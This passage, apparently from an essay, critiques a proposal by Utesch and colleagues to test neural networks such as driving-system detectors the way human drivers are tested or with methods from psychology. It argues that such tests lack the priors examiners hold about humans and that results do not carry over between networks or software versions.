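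The main objection to a driving test for networks, which Utesch and colleagues raise themselves, is that the human test is short only because examiners can assume so much about the candidate. A learner may need only about 30 hours of lessons, but has already spent 16 to 21 years finding their way around the world, including 10 to 15 years in traffic. In Britain, the examiner checks a candidate's eyesight by asking them to read one number plate from 20 metres. Someone who can do that can also see a child in a red coat, a fallen cyclist or a person in a wheelchair, so the examiner doesn't test these separately, but a network that reads number plates perfectly might miss all three.

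The examiner starts with a strong, well-founded prior about human beings, so the test only has to identify the candidates who don't fit it. The examiner has no comparable prior for a network. Getting the same confidence from observation alone would require applying the zero-failure rule, and a 45-minute drive would provide very little evidence.

The comparison with psychology has a similar weakness. Findings about memory apply to people who never took part in the experiments because human brains work in much the same way. But two networks with the same score can fail on different inputs, so a model of one detector's abilities may not apply to another. Utesch and colleagues accept that an assessment holds only for one version of the software, and that an update can remove an ability. They hope standard experiments would make it cheaper to test each new version. Their paper reports no such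 experiments, and they say studies are still needed to find out whether the methods work.
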